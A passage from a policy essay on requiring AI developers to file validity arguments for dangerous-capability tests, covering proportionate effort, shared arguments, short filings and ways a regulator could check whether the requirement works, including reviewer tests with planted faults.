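A regulator could scale the effort to the stakes. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by practitioners, aims for safety cases that are "proportionate to the confidence required". For AI, a score that only triggers a report might need a page, while a score that releases a developer from strong safeguards would need the full argument. The rule should set these levels, because developers would be tempted to describe their own stakes as low. Scaling the effort would save a lot of work on minor duties but do less about the shortage of specialists, who would still have to write and review the highest-stakes arguments.

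Developers that use the same test could share most of the argument. If 20 of the 30 assumptions concern the grading, the tasks and the cut score, one shared document can defend them for every developer. Each developer would then write up only the remaining ten, mostly about elicitation and its own model, in 80 hours instead of 240. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) expect agreed templates to reduce assessment time and make assessors more consistent, though they do not measure the saving.

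A mistake in the shared part of an argument would affect every developer that relied on it, and people read familiar text less closely. The Military Aviation Authority warns that reuse can make safety cases routine, and that people should worry when the cases all start to look alike. Habli and his colleagues found very few reports of safety engineers reusing argument patterns, particularly between organisations. A shared argument for the hacking test would therefore need its own review, and each developer should have to state how its model differs from those the argument was written for.

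Filings could also be short. After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave recommended succinct, easily understood documents written by the people who run the system. The Center for Assessment says validity arguments can become so complex that people give up on doing the studies. It praises three plain questions from the testing specialist Lorrie Shepard: What is the test supposed to achieve? What are the arguments for and against that aim? What other effects does the test have, helpful or harmful?

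A developer could answer those questions about the hacking test in a few pages. But a short filing can leave out the detail that would expose a mistake, and a court may later treat the gap as proof that nobody considered the issue. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, thought a safety case did not need to contain every detailed risk assessment if it named the methods and listed where to find the rest. Under this approach, the developer of the 40% model could state in one sentence of the filing that scores stopped rising after 300 hours and link to the logs. A reviewer who doubted the sentence could then check it, which is more useful than reading a longer explanation.

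### How to tell whether the requirement had failed

The regulator could keep a public record of what each filing changed. One entry might describe a developer that found a broken tool while writing its argument, repeated the test and got 52% instead of 40%, which triggered the duty to delay release. Because most changes would probably happen before anyone filed, the regulator should compare the final argument with the test plan registered at the start. Developers could game the record by planting small mistakes and then correcting them, so the regulator should count only changes that affected a duty, a cut score or the way testers drew out a model's abilities.

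An empty record would eventually show that the requirement was not worth its cost. With the figures above, the filings break even if one in 28 leads to the repair of a weak test. If the true rate were that high, the chance of seeing no repairs in 83 independent filings would be

(27/28)⁸³ ≈ 0.049

So 83 filings without a repair would be fairly strong evidence of failure. But few companies build the most capable models, so collecting that many filings could take years.

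The regulator could get an answer sooner by testing reviewers with planted faults. It could take 40 old filings, put a serious fault in half of them, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. The fault might be a claim about tools that the logs contradict, which would be comparable to the Nimrod's missing fire suppression system. If reviewers accepted 18 of the 20 sound filings and 17 of the 20 faulty ones, their approval would be almost no evidence that a filing was sound. It would be useful evidence if they accepted only six of the faulty ones.

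The test would not show whether developers had cut back on testing to write validity arguments. To find out, the regulator could ask developers to report the staff hours they spent on elicitation before and after the rule took effect. It could also have outside testers rerun the hacking test on a random sample of models with accepted arguments. If the hours fell and the outside testers got low-scoring models over the cut score as often as they had before the rule, the regulator should stop requiring the arguments and assign the reviewers to the reruns.
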